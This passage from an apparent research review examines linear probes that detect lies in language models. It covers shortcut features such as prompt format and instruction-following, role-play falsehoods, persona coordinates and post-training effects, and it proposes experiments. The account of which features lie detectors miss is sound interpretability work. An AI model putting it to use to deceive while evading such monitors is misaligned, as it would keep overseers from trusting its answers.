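*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) shows how little a successful transfer can prove. Nyoma trained probes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to separate lies from honest answers in geography, science and history. All six transfers between subjects had an AUROC of 1.000.

Each subject had only 12 facts. More importantly, every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected the game would get a perfect score without representing deception. Nyoma acknowledges this and recommends testing on a different format of lie. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, as we would expect if a surface feature of the prompt were enough to tell lies from honest answers.

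The experiment varied the subject but kept the same shortcut throughout, so testing on more subjects would have added little. A better control would be a fiction game in which the character tells the truth. If the probe classified those answers as lies, it would have learned to detect the game. Nyoma also reports a mean AUROC of 0.821 on a test that changed both the model and the format of the lies. That result is better evidence of a shared signal than the perfect scores.

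### Falsehoods told in character

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) began with almost 1,500 yes-or-no questions that three models answered correctly as ordinary assistants but falsely in character, for example as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard. To remove the clue in the prompt, they placed both the true and the false answer after the prompt that sets up the character, then tested eight earlier probes on these answers.

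They also built three tests in which the true answer lacks a feature that usually accompanies truth. In one, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely. In another, the character privately believes the false answer. In the third, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, including an adapted earlier probe and the team's new one.

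| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer unlikely | Character believes the false answer | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
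| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe: statements in chat format, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All the older probes shown score far below 0.5 in the last column. They evidently respond to whether an answer follows instructions, which coincides with truth in most of their training data. The new probe's training data include questions with an instruction to always answer "No" when the truth is "Yes", or the reverse. These questions separate truth from following instructions, just as photographs of cows on sand separate cows from grass in an image classifier's training data.

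Varying the new probe's data helped when it separated truth from obedience. Adding a third subject made almost no difference to the probe's scores, but adding the instructions to answer falsely raised its score in the last column from 0.11 to 1.00. Von Klinski and colleagues see training data as the main difference between the probes, but the choice of token also matters. Reading the activity at the end of the turn, rather than at the end of the statement, raised the first-row probe's score from 0.63 to 0.90 on the same data.

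The new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the team designed its training data with those features in mind. Its results on the characters are more informative. They were weaker on another model, Gemma 3, where the probe's AUROC for the wizard was only 0.69 when both answers followed the character's prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three special tests but only 0.17 on the characters under the same condition, so some other misleading feature must remain.

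The datasets also differ in what counts as a lie. In the role-play data, a false statement is a lie even if the character would believe it. In the data where the model pretends to be dishonest, a true statement is the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would pass the first test and get every pair in the second the wrong way round. Researchers have to decide whether a probe should detect falsehood or broken expectations before they can say that it has failed.

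### Probes in persona coordinates

A probe can also use variety from outside its labelled training set. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) started from the idea that a model's behaviour depends on which character it is simulating, an idea also used to explain emergent misalignment. They had a model play characters such as a whistleblower, a fact-checker, a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, asked each the same questions, and averaged the model's activity for each character. They found the three directions along which these averages differed most, and trained probes on only those three coordinates.

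On five datasets about deception and five about sycophancy, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most pairs of datasets. The largest gains for deception came where ordinary probes transferred badly, and some probes became less accurate on their own training dataset. This pattern makes sense if three coordinates leave less room for shortcuts but also discard some useful detail. The evidence is limited because the models had 3 and 8 billion parameters and the test sets contained between 22 and 201 examples.

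### The probe's data and the model's data

The improvements from persona coordinates and from instructions to answer falsely came without changing the language model's weights, so its representations stayed the same. Variety in a probe's training data changes what the probe finds in those representations. These results therefore don't show that training a language model on more varied data would give it a more general representation of truth.

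To study that, researchers have to use the same probing method on models with different training. Ying and colleagues did this with Llama models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Afterwards, the figures were 0.59 and 0.62. Post-training seems to have moved the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods. In the Qwen models, however, the change appeared only when the team put a stronger penalty on the probes' weights, so the comparison depends partly on the probe. It also doesn't isolate the effect of varied data, because post-training changes the kind of data and the training objective as well.

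### What would decide between one representation and many

A direction that can be used to detect truth may not steer a model towards correct answers. Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller Llama model's activity along various truth directions and tested it on factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. The general direction may therefore be useful for monitoring even if it plays no part in how the model answers. But the effects were small, and factual questions favour directions found in factual data.

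In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) found the opposite combination: a direction that, like many function vectors, influenced answers without being general. They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and words. Shifting activity along the direction from one earlier probe affected the correct word more than a random word, and the effect was almost as strong as with the direction from their own new probe. However, the earlier probe transferred poorly between subjects.

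Truth may also need more than one axis. The directions for true and false statements were not exact opposites, and a separate signal marked statements about invented things, such as a city that doesn't exist. That signal might reflect unfamiliar names rather than the statements' lack of a truth value. But a single representation of truth could span several dimensions, so finding more than one direction doesn't prove that a model has several representations.

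A more decisive study would first fix one definition of a lie, such as a statement that contradicts the answer the model gives when it has no reason to lie. Researchers would collect many kinds of lie and make sure that truth varies independently of obedience, likelihood and the character's beliefs. They would train probes on 2, 4, 8 and 16 kinds and test them on kinds left out of training. If the model has one shared representation of truth, accuracy on the held-out kinds should approach that of a probe trained on them directly. If it has many local ones, accuracy should stay low however many other kinds the probe has seen, unless some of those are closely related to the held-out kinds.

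They would then remove the shared directions from the model's activity and train new probes on the kinds left out. If those probes did no better than chance, and the model also became worse at telling true from false statements of every kind, that would be strong evidence for one representation. So far, the evidence from erasing directions suggests overlapping representations, each shared by several domains, rather than a single one. When Ying and colleagues removed the information about one kind of truth from Llama's activity, new probes still worked almost perfectly on each of the other kinds, but they now transferred to some domains and failed on others.

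To find out how a model's training data shape its representation of truth, researchers could adapt the proposed experiment with characters who have invented habits. They would train one model on text in which speakers who are wrong about geography are usually wrong about medicine too, and another on text in which errors in the two subjects are independent. They would then train identical probes on both models. If the probes transferred between subjects only in the first model, its training data would have led it to form a shared representation. If they transferred equally well in both, a shared representation could form without a link between a speaker's errors in the two subjects.
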